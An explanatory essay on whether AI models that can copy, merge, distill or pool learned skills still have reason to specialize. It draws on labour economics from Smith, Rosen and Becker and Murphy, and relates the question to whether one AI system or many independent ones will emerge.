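# Copying and merging learned skills: do AI systems still have a reason to specialize?

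## The division of labour, trained models, and the question of one AI or many

A surgeon spends years learning to operate, and colleagues need years of watching, assisting and practising to acquire the same skill. Whatever they have not learned is lost when the surgeon dies. An AI model that has learned a skill is a computer file, so it can be copied. Kimi K2, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on an external hard drive. *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), a technical post by the software group LMSYS, compares ways of moving Kimi K2 from the machines that train it to the machines that run it. Going through disk storage takes several minutes, and a direct network broadcast takes about 50 seconds. Moonshot's own tool, *Checkpoint Engine*, updates the model across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds.

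The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton traces the difference to hardware. What a brain, or a computer built like one, has learned depends on the quirks of its particular hardware, so the knowledge dies with that hardware. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls such computation mortal. Digital computers use more energy and need very precise manufacture, but any of them can run exactly the same model.

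Economists have long asked why people specialize, and some of the reasons come from how slowly humans learn. It is not obvious which of those reasons still apply to an AI system that can copy what it knows. This bears on a newer question, whether the future holds many separate AI systems or only a few.

### Dividing work and dividing skills

The division of labour is the splitting of work so that different workers do different tasks and then combine or exchange the results. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give a small worked example of why it pays. In their imaginary economy a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer scores the reverse, and every product needs both. They rate a worker or a firm by the harmonic mean of the two average skills *a* and *b*,

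L = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*),

which lies close to the lower number when the two are far apart. A coder alone comes out at 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A firm with equal numbers of each has average skills of 5 and 5 and comes out at 5. With six people to a firm, output per person is 5.0 units if all six are coders and 13.8 if three are writers. Imas and his co-authors chose these numbers for illustration, so the size of the jump tells us little. The mechanism is that a weak skill holds back everything a person makes alone, and a colleague can cover for it.

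Dividing work also adds work, because people have to hand tasks over, explain them and check that the pieces fit. In the same example, twelve specialists produce 165.3 units as two firms of six but only 158.9 as one firm of twelve.

The example also shows a smaller gain: workers can benefit from doing different things even when their skills are the same. Six coders with identical skills produce 5.0 units each when they work together and 3.6 each when they work alone, because together they can split up the job.

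The word "specialization" covers two situations. Role specialization means that different workers, or different copies of one model, do different tasks at a given time, whether or not their skills differ. Skill specialization means that different workers or models have learned different things, so one cannot simply replace another. Identical twins who grew up doing the same chores specialize by role if one cooks while the other does the laundry, and they can easily swap the next week. A lawyer and a plumber cannot swap so easily because they have different skills. Economists have built models in which the cost of learning is enough to turn people who start out the same into lawyers and plumbers.

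It can be hard to tell whether the agents in an AI system are differently trained models or copies of one model. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do any task humans routinely do), describes four AI agents producing a financial report. One agent hands out the work and writes the summary, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures from the filings, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trend. These could be four models with different training. They could also be copies of one model with different instructions and tools, in which case any of them could take over from any other once it had the right tools. The finished report might look the same either way.

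### What a trained model contains

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are very large calculations, arranged in layers of simple units, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, the network attempts an example, and the training program measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After a very large number of these steps, the weights hold what the network has learned. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, so they take up about a terabyte. A skill such as French grammar is usually spread over a great many weights, many of which also serve other skills, so nobody can point to the part of the file that contains it.

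The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers train a model in stages. They first train the network on a huge and varied collection of text, images or other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a broadly trained base model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A fine-tune is a base model that someone has trained further on a narrower task or body of data, such as the large collection of radiological images in the report's example. The fine-tune starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them, so it does not have to relearn what a picture is or how English works.

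A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The information a copy receives during a job goes into its context, the material available to it at that moment. Two copies of a model can therefore have identical weights but different information about their work. That information becomes part of the model only if someone trains the model on it.

### Four ways to move a learned skill

An exact copy of a model's weights has all the original's skills and flaws, and nobody needs to understand how a skill works to copy it. However, copying does not combine the skills of different models. The owner of a legal model and a plumbing model can make a thousand copies of each and still have no model that can do both legal and plumbing work.

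Merging is an attempt to get that combined model by arithmetic, turning the weights of two or more trained models into one set with little or no further training. The simplest version averages each weight in the first model with its counterpart in the second. This requires the models to have corresponding weights, as two fine-tunes of the same base model normally do.

In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model until it produces similar outputs. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so the two can differ in size and design, and the method can work even when the teacher's owner keeps the weights secret. Hinton describes human education similarly, as a younger machine learning to mimic an older one, and calls it "a slow and painful process".

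Pooled learning means training one model on the experience or outputs of many models or copies. A developer might deploy a thousand copies with different customers and then train a successor on the records from all the copies. Identical copies can also share what they learn more directly. Each copy computes how its own data would change the weights, and then all of them apply the average change.

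That last procedure looks much like merging because both involve averaging, but they differ in when the averaging happens. Copies that average their changes throughout training never diverge, whereas merging is an attempt to combine models that already have.

Writers in this area use terms loosely, and "merge" causes the most confusion. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company run by a central AI that sends out specialized copies of itself and keeps reabsorbing what they have learned. Patel calls this merging, though most of it is pooled learning in the sense just given. In a talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge uses the word for AI agents that combine their goals and act as one agent when they might otherwise have traded. Two AIs can agree to pursue a joint goal without averaging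 their weights, and a model made by averaging weights may not pursue the goals of both originals. Evidence about one kind of merging therefore should not count as evidence about the other without further argument.

### One AI system or many

How skills move between models matters beyond engineering because it bears on how many powerful AI systems there will be. Writers on the long-run future of AI distinguish a unipolar outcome, in which one AI system, or whoever controls it, dominates the rest of the world, from a multipolar one, in which several independent AI systems hold comparable power. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Millidge calls these outcomes monotheism and polytheism and points out that polytheism ranges from an oligopoly of a few AIs to a population so large that it behaves like a market or an ecosystem.

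If a single system ends up in control, the future depends on that system's goals, and its makers may get only one chance to set them well. Millidge sees more room for error if there are many AIs. People can learn from the faults of early AIs when they build later ones, and a large enough majority of well-behaved AIs may be able to contain a dangerous one, provided that attack is not much easier than defence. But competition among many AIs is also dangerous, because those that devote effort to helping humans may lose out to those that put everything into growth. Millidge leans towards expecting many AIs rather than one, but calls confident predictions of this kind foolhardy.

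Specialization is one reason to expect many AI systems rather than one. People and firms depend on one another because none of them can do everything, and AI systems may end up in a similar arrangement. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a top general model is too expensive for most tasks, so buyers look for something cheaper that is good enough, and many specialized agents emerge to meet that demand. They think general intelligence may first appear in a network of such agents, each passing on the work it cannot do. Millidge's talk draws a parallel with organisms, which have limited energy and cannot excel at everything, and this encourages species to specialize.

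The ease of moving skills between models is a reason to doubt that AIs would specialize and trade. If a model can take on what another has learned, neither may need the other for long. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an online essay, asks why AIs that can share weights would stay separate enough to need trade. Millidge leans towards many AIs, but compares sharing weights to the way bacteria pass genes directly to one another, and notes that it could make a population of AIs more alike.

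*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes two possible outcomes and does not choose between them. One is enormous collectives of nearly uniform AIs that continuously share what they know. The other is a shifting mixture of very diverse specialists and generalists, organised by something like a market. The paper defines ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at almost everything.

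Knowing which outcome has come about requires counting AI systems, and the number of running copies is a poor guide. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances. The balance of power depends on the number of independent AI systems, meaning systems under different control or with different aims. A company that runs a million copies of one model for its own ends has one independent system. If it replaces half of the copies with a legal model and the other half with a plumbing model, the models are highly specialized in their skills, but together they are still one independent system. Two rival governments that run identical copies of a model, each for its own purposes, have two independent systems.

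Aims are harder to check than ownership. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *AGIs as collectives*, describes a group of AIs that may begin as identical copies, take up different roles and cooperate so closely that it makes sense to regard the whole group as one AI. Ngo adds that the members may still have different goals. A reader commenting on the post proposes that there is more than one AI if their final goals differ enough that it is reasonable to model them with game theory, the study of how agents choose when each must consider the others' choices. One sign would be an AI that randomises its actions so that another cannot predict them. The reader also lists nine degrees of relatedness between two AIs, from exact duplicates, through networks trained from a common ancestor, to networks of entirely different design. Many real systems will fall somewhere in the middle.

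## How the cost of learning makes people specialize

In the example from Imas and his co-authors, the coder and the writer already have different skills when they join a firm. Economists since Adam Smith have tried to explain how people come to differ, and one of their main answers is that learning takes a lot of time and effort. Smith begins *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) by crediting the division of labour with most of the skill, dexterity and judgment people bring to their work.

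Smith gave three reasons why dividing a job raises output. People who do one task all day become more dexterous, waste no time moving between tasks, and are more likely to invent machinery that helps. The gain in dexterity can be large. The notes to Econlib's *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, the book's second chapter, quote an example from Smith's lectures. A country smith unused to making nails will work very hard to make three or four hundred bad ones in a day, while a boy used to the work easily makes two thousand much better ones.

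Of these gains, only dexterity clearly depends on learning. A cook who is equally good at chopping and frying still loses time switching between them, so saving that time is a reason to specialize in a role even when everyone has the same skills.

The second chapter also argues that differences in talent are often more the effect of the division of labour than its cause. A philosopher and a street porter, Smith writes, were perhaps very much alike until they were six or eight years old. Around then they went into different occupations, and their talents grew apart. (The word "perhaps" is missing from the second and third editions, but it is back in the errata to the fourth.)

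Smith's account of how trades begin starts with a hunter who already makes bows better than anyone else in the tribe, exchanges them for meat, and eventually becomes a full-time armourer. Practice may have increased what was only a small initial advantage, but Smith does not explain where that advantage came from. In a note to Econlib's text, an editor complains that Smith partly ignores and partly denies another benefit of dividing labour, which is that people can do the work they are naturally fit for.

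However, natural differences do little good without exchange. Smith points out that a mastiff and a greyhound differ by nature far more than a philosopher and a porter do, but dogs do not barter, so the mastiff gets nothing from the greyhound's speed. People who can trade can live off a single skill, which gives them a reason to develop one.

### Learning as an investment

In *Specialization and Human Capital* (1983), Sherwin Rosen, a labour economist at the University of Chicago, turned this into an argument about investment. He starts from the cost of learning a skill, meaning the time and other resources a person must spend before using it. This cost is fixed. Law school takes three years whether the graduate then practises law for a month or for four decades. But the benefit grows in proportion to use. The return on learning a skill is therefore highest when a person uses it as much as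 possible, and someone with two skills has to leave each idle some of the time.

People who are identical at the start can therefore gain by learning different things and trading the results. *Sherwin Rosen* (McLaughlin, 2020), a survey of Rosen's work, finds a similar theme in his later writing, where he traced much inequality to the choices of people who began as equals.

Suppose that each worker has 10,000 hours and that people want equal amounts of two goods. Each good requires its own skill, which takes 2,000 hours to learn, and an hour of skilled work makes one unit. A generalist who learns both skills has 6,000 hours left, enough to make 3,000 units of each good. Two specialists each learn one skill and have 8,000 hours left, so together they make 8,000 units of each good. That is 4,000 of each per worker, a third more than the generalist makes. No worker has any special talent, so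 the specialists make more only because neither has to learn the other's skill.

The example so far leaves out coordination, the extra work that comes with dividing a job. If coordination takes 2,000 hours of each specialist's time, each has 6,000 hours left for production. They then make 3,000 units of each good per worker, the same as the generalist, so specializing no longer increases output.

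The same reasoning works for any number of skills. If people need *m* goods and each skill takes *L* hours to learn, a specialist saves (*m* − 1) × *L* hours of learning, and specializing pays as long as coordination takes less time than that. The advantage grows quickly with the number of skills:

| Skills needed | Units of each good, generalist | Units of each good per worker, specialists | Coordination hours per specialist that cancel the gain |
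|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1,333 | 2,667 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 1,600 | 8,000 |

With five skills to learn, the generalist spends all 10,000 hours in training and never makes anything.

The gain from specializing depends on how long learning takes compared with the time available for using the skill. If the workers in the two-skill case had 100,000 hours each, a generalist would make 48,000 units of each good, while specialists would average 49,000 of each per worker, a gain of only about 2%. If learning took no time, as it would if workers could copy a skill, each worker's 10,000 hours would yield an average of 5,000 units of each good whether or not they specialized, and even a little time spent on coordination would make specialists less productive than generalists.

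Specialists also need enough customers. In the model in *Superstars and Renaissance Men* (Walker, 2005), a person who puts all their effort into one product pushes down its price, which is a good reason to make several products in a small market. Each producer has less effect on the price in a large market, so people can make fewer products.

### Balancing depth against coordination

In the two-skill example, workers learn a skill completely in 2,000 hours, but real surgeons and lawyers can keep improving for decades. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, a reprint of their 1992 article), Becker and Murphy build a model in which more learning always helps. They assume, as Smith roughly did, that all workers start out identical. They do not deny that people differ by nature, but they have no doubt that acquired differences matter far more.

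Making their one good requires a continuous range of tasks, which they number *s* from 0 to 1. Output is only as large as output on the least-supplied task:

Y = min Y(s), for 0 ≤ s ≤ 1.

A factory with a thousand car bodies and ten engines can finish ten cars. Output on each task equals the hours of work on it, W(s), times the output per hour, E(s). Output per hour depends on the hours the worker has spent learning that task, S(s):

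Y(s) = E(s) × W(s), where E(s) = d × H^γ × S(s)^θ.

Here H is general knowledge, such as schooling or the state of science, and *d* and γ are positive constants. The exponent θ sets how strongly learning a task raises productivity at it.

A worker with a given amount of time for a task has to split it between learning and working. Output is highest when the worker spends a share θ/(1 + θ) of that time learning. Output then grows in proportion to the total time raised to the power 1 + θ, so doubling the time more than doubles the output. If θ is 0.5, it multiplies output by about 2.8.

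A team can take advantage of this. If *n* workers divide the tasks equally, each worker covers 1/*n* of them and can give each one *n* times as much time as a person working alone could. Output per team member then comes to

B(H, n) = A × H^γ × n^θ,

where A is a constant that depends on *d* and θ. As long as θ is greater than zero, output per person keeps rising as the team grows.

The specialists in this model spend the same share of their time learning as a generalist does, but they learn fewer tasks, each more thoroughly. The specialists in the two-skill example benefited by saving time instead. Both benefits depend on learning taking time. If θ were zero, study would add nothing to productivity, *n* would drop out of the formula, and a larger team would produce no more per person than someone working alone.

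Becker and Murphy then subtract a coordination cost per member, C(n), which also rises with the size of the team. Members of a large team have more reason to shirk, because each gets a smaller share of what the team produces. Any specialist whose task is essential can hold out for a bigger share, and there are more chances for somebody to pass on wrong information. Net output per member is

y = B(H, n) − C(n).

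The best team size is the one at which the extra output per member from adding another specialist just equals the extra coordination cost per member. In calculus notation, B and C have the same slope with respect to *n*:

∂B/∂n = ∂C/∂n.

Suppose, for illustration, that θ is 0.5, A × H^γ is 1, and each member of a team of n people loses 0.1 × n to coordination. A person working alone nets 0.9. In a team of 25, which is the best size, each member produces 5, loses 2.5 to coordination and keeps 2.5. In a team of 100, each member produces 10 and loses all of it. Halving the loss to coordination raises the best size from 25 to 100, and so does an increase in general knowledge that doubles A × H^γ. The exact increase depends on these invented numbers, but in the model, easier coordination and greater general knowledge both lead to narrower specialists.

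Most pediatricians, for example, do not specialize in a single childhood disease, although they would presumably learn more about it if they did. This is because parents often do not know what is wrong with their child and would have to take the child from one specialist to another. Some doctors do specialize in childhood cancer or liver disease, where detection and treatment require so much knowledge that the extra coordination is worth it.

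People can also avoid coordination by learning a second skill themselves if it requires a small enough investment. Otherwise, they work with someone who has that skill. In Becker and Murphy's example, economists who study the law can collaborate with lawyers or take a law degree, and economists who study health can collaborate with doctors or take a medical degree. Joint degrees are more common in law and economics than in health economics, which Becker and Murphy attribute to the much greater investment that a medical degree requires.

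### Doctors, lawyers and inventors

Smith thought that the size of the market was the main limit on specialization. Becker and Murphy think that coordination cost is usually the tighter limit, because any large city has many specialists with nearly the same skills. These specialists could divide up their field further if the number of customers were the only thing holding them back. Becker and Murphy also ask why the pin factories of Smith's day did not combine and split the work more finely, though they concede that there are other possible explanations, such as that the factories might have made pins of different quality.

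Evidence from American lawyers fits both views. In *Specialization, Firms, and Markets* (2009), Garicano and Hubbard use census data on law offices, focusing on small and fairly isolated markets, and find that lawyers specialize more in larger markets. Smith would predict this, but Becker and Murphy could reply that specialists can also work together more easily in a dense city. Coordination costs are reflected in how lawyers form firms. Specialists in corporate, banking and probate law tend to work in the same firms, while firms that handle litigation are more likely to keep to one field.

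The national figures that Garicano and Hubbard report also show that specialization can change quickly. General practitioners made up 44.2% of lawyers in 1982, 30.7% in 1987 and 29.1% in 1992. Law is unlikely to have become so much harder to learn between 1982 and 1987, so something besides learning cost must have contributed to the drop. Garicano and Hubbard attribute part of the growth in banking, corporate and property law over those years to the business cycle.

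Over longer periods, the growth of knowledge is a more plausible cause. Becker and Murphy estimate that no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American physicians when they wrote. But they note that American physicians were much more specialized than physicians in Canada and Western Europe, who presumably had much the same medical knowledge. That gap must come from something else, such as differences in how countries pay for and organize care.

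Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The burden of knowledge and the 'death of the Renaissance man'*, argues that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can study for longer or learn a narrower field, and those who choose a narrower field need collaborators. Jones tested this using inventors' dates of birth and US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and the average number of inventors on a patent rose by about 17% per decade. Among inventors who had patented alone more than once, the chance of switching technical fields between one patent and the next fell by about 6% per decade.

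Each of these trends could have another cause. Cheaper phone calls and email would lead to bigger teams even if there were no more to learn, and young people may stay in education longer for the sake of the credential. But Jones also compared fields, and found that teams were larger and inventors more specialized in deeper fields, where a patent built on a longer chain of earlier patents. Cheap email does not easily explain that pattern, because it should have affected every field. Age at first patent hardly varied between fields, which Jones explains by saying that people who enter a deep field learn a narrower part of it instead of studying for longer. This fits the model, but it also makes the rise in age over time weaker evidence than the figures on teams and specialization.

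The online essay *Against the burden of knowledge* objects that a discovery can also make old knowledge unnecessary. For example, astronomers who wanted to improve on Copernicus by replacing circular orbits with ellipses did not first need to master Ptolemy's complicated system of circles upon circles for predicting where the planets would appear. The objection is fair, because the amount to learn will not necessarily keep growing. Jones's figures suggest that it was growing for American inventors in the last quarter of the twentieth century, but a discovery that simplifies a field could still reverse the trend there.

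Harder problems may push people to specialize even if the total amount of knowledge stays the same. In Anderson's (2011) model, workers choose between a specialist's depth and a generalist's wider range of problems. Range is worth more when problems are simple, but depth becomes worth more as they get harder, so workers specialize. Anderson adds that society may then end up with too few generalists, because the best choice for each worker need not be the best for everyone.

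### Passing a skill to another person

All of this assumes that people cannot pass on a skill, whether through teaching, books or software, without the learner putting in time. Printing another copy of a surgery textbook costs very little, but each new reader still has to study it and then practise.

Teaching also takes up the teacher's time. In another part of Becker and Murphy's model, students learn in proportion to their teachers' knowledge, and they learn more when there are more teachers per student, though each additional teacher adds less than the one before. They cite a randomized experiment in Tennessee that found that smaller classes improved performance, although many other studies found no such effect. Knowledge in the model lasts only one generation, so every new cohort has to spend its youth learning.

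Adults who change occupation face a similar burden. Shin (2021) models a labour market in which occupations come to require more occupation-specific training, so skills from one become less useful in another. People who switch then spend longer training at low wages, so many stay where they are, even for less pay. The model accounts for 60% of the decline in the rate at which American workers separate from their jobs. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is the one in Rosen's argument. Even when other people already have a skill, it is of little use to a worker who would need years to learn it.

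Software comes closest to copying an expert's skill for others to use. Millions of people can file their taxes without training in accountancy because programmers have written part of an accountant's skill into tax software as explicit rules. However, the users do not acquire the skill, so they need an accountant when a case falls outside the rules. Much expert work also depends on tacit knowledge, which experts can use but cannot fully put into words. A radiologist skilled at reading X-rays, for example, usually has to look at each patient's image. Hospitals can save the radiologist time by having trainees read the routine images, but an expert still has to read the difficult ones.

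People can therefore learn each other's skills, but doing so takes time. Making learning faster can either weaken or strengthen specialization. If a better textbook cut the learning time in the two-skill example from 2,000 hours to 1,000, a generalist would make 4,000 units of each good and specialists would make 4,500 per worker. The advantage of specializing would shrink from a third to an eighth. In Becker and Murphy's model, greater general knowledge makes each hour of study more productive, and people respond by specializing more. The results differ because each skill in the example can be learned completely, whereas workers in Becker and Murphy's model can always get better. Easier learning should thus favour generalists in work that people can master completely, and specialists in work where there is always more worth learning.

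### How much learning cost explains

In a 2002 address to the American Economic Association, Rosen called the fuller use of acquired skills by far the most important reason for specialization in the whole economy, which is an expert judgment and not a measured share. His claim is most convincing for occupations with long training. A hospital could not easily do without separate surgeons and radiologists, because no one has time to become good at both jobs and then spend a career using both skills. The claim is much less convincing for work people can learn in an afternoon. Two people who pack boxes may divide the job, but this saves them almost no training.

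The cost of learning also cannot explain who ends up in which occupation. If everyone started out identical, it would not matter who became the surgeon and who the plumber. But some people have steadier hands or better eyesight, and such differences can lead people to specialize even when training is short. There are other reasons to divide work that are unrelated to learning. It saves the time lost in switching between tasks, as Smith pointed out, and some equipment only pays for itself if somebody uses it all day.

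Some animals divide labour without anything like a human apprenticeship. Becker and Murphy point to honeybees, whose division of labour has a genetic basis. Bees of different ages do different jobs, and smaller colonies divide the work less.

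## The argument that transferable skills remove the need to specialize

If people specialize largely because skills take years to learn and cannot be copied between minds, then minds that can exchange skills might have little reason to specialize. The online essay *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* makes this case in response to the AI policy researcher Seb Krier, who wrote that people overrate individual intelligence and that most innovation comes from cooperation and competition. The essay argues that humans collaborate because "we can't fit all knowledge in one head" and nobody lives long enough to master everything. On this view, a mind without those limits would not need to collaborate.

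The author argues that economics suits humans because people cannot directly share what is in their heads, learning is slow, explanations don't convey everything, and working together takes negotiation. A person's abilities also compete for the same brain, so a doctor who is also a lawyer cannot practise both at once. None of this may apply to artificial general intelligence. An AI that had mastered contract law would pass the relevant weights to another AI, "like copying a file", and the second AI would gain years of experience in milliseconds.

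### Biology, human economies and a future AI society

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar idea by asking why trade and specialization exist. They seem to him to matter mainly where many individuals have different skills and resources and a limited ability to transfer skills. He then compares living things, human economies and a possible society of AIs.

| | Biology | Human economies | Future AI society |
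|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | Genes, but not brains | None | Brains and machines |
| Recombination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Communication | None or very little | Medium bandwidth | Very high bandwidth |
| Cooperation | Low, with much conflict | Fairly high | ? Very high |
| Planning | None | Medium | ? Cosmic in scale |
| Specialization | Much | Much | ? Little |
| Centralization | None | Little | ? High |
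| Sovereign individuals | Vastly many | Many, somewhat sovereign | ? One |

The question marks are Gietelink Oldenziel's own. He puts one beside every entry about how the AI society would be organized, including "little specialization" and the single sovereign, but none beside copying, recombination or communication. His caution is reasonable because the last column is an extrapolation. Biology and human economies both have a great deal of specialization, but nobody can copy a brain in either, so the two existing cases are not evidence of what happens when copying becomes possible.

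Gietelink Oldenziel used the comparison to criticize economists and others who expect humans and AIs to flourish side by side through trade. Matthew Barnett, a researcher he named, replied that this misdescribed his view. Barnett expects humans to become economically obsolete, though peacefully, and to keep trading their property and government benefits for goods, much as retired people do.

Gietelink Oldenziel then asked how many different AI individuals Barnett expected. Barnett replied that it depends on how one tells AIs apart. He said they will be harder to separate than people, because most will have no bodies and will share information more easily than humans can. He compared the question to asking how many "ant units" there are, since a colony contains many ants but can also count as one unit. He added that the right count depends on what one is trying to find out.

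### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea is older than today's language models. In a summary of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence within 25 years and then far surpass it. One reason he gave was "the ability of machines to instantly share their knowledge".

Other early versions concern uploads, which are hypothetical human minds running as software. In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson analysed a society in which people could copy uploads freely but each upload remained a separate individual. Kaj Sotala (2009), in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, doubted that they would stay separate. Sotala starts from research that treats a group of people as a single system for processing information. In an airliner's cockpit, for example, the other pilots overhear flight control giving the captain a new altitude and begin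 adjusting the plane while the captain is still talking. If the groups that process information fastest do best, uploads would have a strong incentive to connect their minds directly. Those that connected would gradually lose some of their individuality and outcompete the rest.

Sotala expected this to take time. Each mind might need a custom connection, and closely linked minds could damage one another, just as connected computers can spread viruses. Copies of one person would have an advantage, because a method of connecting two of them should work for the others and they could trust each other as much as they trust themselves.

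Three years later, *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) described how such minds might join. A coalesced mind can draw on everything its members know, although no member has had to learn it all. The minds are joined by adding connections between them, not by averaging their weights. Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist joined to a physicist. Some link between the two fields may be visible only to someone who knows both deeply. The economist and the physicist could find it by explaining their subjects to each other at length, but they would first have to know that the explanation was worth the time. A coalesced mind might notice the link without that explanation. If so, joining minds would save years of study and also produce ideas that a team of separate specialists would miss.

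### The argument in six premises

The argument below combines these writers' reasoning, though they do not all agree with every part of it.

1. People specialize mainly because learning a skill is costly and the result stays in one head.
2. Duplicating an AI's skill costs far less than learning it did.
3. Skills that AIs have learned separately can come together in one system without serious loss.
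4. Whoever wants to combine those skills can get them.
5. No other reason for specialization is strong enough to replace the lost one.

   *So advanced AIs need not specialize.*

6. With less specialization, there will be fewer independent AI systems.

   *So one of the main grounds for expecting many distinct AI systems falls away.*

The argument needs the third premise because copying, however easy, does not combine skills. Sotala and Valpola report Hanson's speculation that copies of a single upload might do much of the work in a profession such as contract law. If the best lawyer were a tenth of a percent better than the next and agreed to unlimited copying, every employer might choose copies of that lawyer. The contract lawyers would then all be alike, but the plumbers would still be copies of a different person.

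*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* supports that premise with the example of the AI industry. The leading general models are the best available at nearly everything AI does well, with minor exceptions such as the board game Go. Every few months someone announces a specialized system that beats them at medical diagnosis or legal reasoning, and a few months later the next general model overtakes it. The paper connects this pattern with the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed that general methods using more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise.

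The same essay also appeals to theory. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter programs. A simpler case shows why combining minds this way looks so promising. Take N predictors, and let P_i(x) be the probability that predictor *i* gives to a sequence of observations *x*. A combined predictor can average them:

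M(x) = (P_1(x) + P_2(x) + … + P_N(x)) / N.

No probability is negative, so M(x) is at least P_i(x)/N for every *i*. A standard way to score a prediction is by its surprise in bits, where an outcome with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, an outcome with a probability of one quarter scores 2, and a lower score is better. On that scale,

log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/P_i(x)) + log₂ N.

With 1,000 predictors, the last term is about 10 bits, so the combination never does more than about 10 bits worse than the best predictor, however long the sequence. If the text is legal, the combined predictor soon relies almost entirely on the members that predict legal text well. In this precise sense, predictors can be combined without serious loss, but the formula leaves out the computation required. The combined predictor has to run all thousand members, and no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction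 in full.

The fourth premise is about access. Two skills may be easy to combine but belong to people who will not share them. Sotala and Valpola list several reasons minds might refuse to coalesce, including privacy and fear that an enemy has built a flawed mind to sabotage the others.

The argument needs the fifth premise because the effort of learning is not the only reason to divide work. Switching between tasks also takes time, for example, and would still do so if skills could be copied.

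The last premise links skills to control. Sotala and Valpola imagine a future in which several coalesced minds have acquired, by trade or theft, nearly all the knowledge that minds can share. The minds no longer specialize in different skills, but they remain independent because their ultimate goals differ. Anyone who expects a single AI therefore needs a further reason to think that sharing skills will also reduce the number of separate aims or owners.

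### Pooling what the copies learn

The argument so far assumes that one AI finishes learning a skill before passing it to another. Identical copies of a model can also share a skill while they are learning it, by averaging their weight changes. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he put the advantage in sharing information at "millions of times". That figure compares humans with copies of a single network, so it is not evidence about merging networks that have already learned different things.

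Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, applies the idea to a company. Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, can know only a little of what happens there because he relies on summaries and meetings. The imagined firm's central AI, "mega-Sundar", would learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision that its specialized copies take part in. Tesla's driving software already learns from the records of millions of drivers. Patel thinks mega-Sundar could learn more efficiently than Tesla's software, through written summaries, the patterns of numbers that models compute internally, or precise edits to its weights.

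In this picture the firm loses none of its workers' tacit knowledge, and miscommunication almost disappears. Coordination would become much easier, along with learning. Easy transfer of skills weakens the reason to specialize, but in Becker and Murphy's model easier coordination leads people to specialize more narrowly.

Patel expects the copies to be highly specialized, partly because a firm can spread the cost of training each kind of expert over many copies. He also suspects that complex skills and tacit knowledge take up a lot of a model's weights, so a copy would include only those it needed. Plain facts take up much less room. Llama-7B, a small model with about 7 billion weights, already stores more facts about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert knows. If a human-level mind needs more than a trillion weights, 7 billion is under 1% of them. A plumbing model might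 therefore store plenty of physics facts without being able to work as a physicist.

Patel is only 25% confident in the essay as a rough description of how such firms will work. He asks why a company that can copy any expert would ever pay another company for help, but he does not think one giant firm is inevitable. A firm's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses now provide, and a firm that grows too large may become insulated from that test.

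### A thousand copies of John von Neumann

John von Neumann was a twentieth-century mathematician who also did important work in physics, economics and computing. In the online discussion *why do people think intelligence will be easy*, one participant argued that putting algorithms like those of the human brain on computer chips would allow a civilization of billions of von Neumanns who could clone themselves instantly and think much faster than humans.

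A critic objected that this ignored economics. Groups of people achieve more than individuals because they specialize and divide the work, so a group of identical von Neumanns would not be much use until its members had retrained for different jobs. That retraining would take time. A von Neumann who was given database work, for example, would first have to learn SQL, a query language invented after his death.

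The first participant thought a copy of the 25-year-old von Neumann would pick up SQL very quickly, and that the ability to work out unfamiliar things matters more to intelligence than what someone already knows. If the copy wanted to build a chemical factory, he could make a dozen more copies of himself. One could spend a few months becoming an expert in chemical engineering while others learned accounting and industrial automation, and then they could plan the factory together. They might not need to train an accountant, since someone would probably be selling a snapshot of an AI that had already learned accounting. But the participant guessed that a single AI that studied all the fields one after another would do better than the team.

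These suggestions all answer the objection, but they lead to different amounts of specialization. If the copies split up the learning, after a few months they are as specialized as any human team. Buying the snapshot saves the time needed to learn accounting, but the buyer still gets a system that specializes in accounting. To make it a chemical engineer as well, somebody would have to combine the two sets of skills or train the system further.

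Only the mind that studies every field becomes a generalist, and it does so by ordinary learning, without merging. If there are twelve fields and each takes three months, one mind needs three years to learn what twelve copies can learn between them in three months. But it has to do this only once. If the later subjects do not damage what it learned from the earlier ones, every copy made afterwards knows all twelve fields. A builder with one urgent factory to plan would probably choose the twelve specialists, while a company expecting to build hundreds of factories might find the three years worthwhile.

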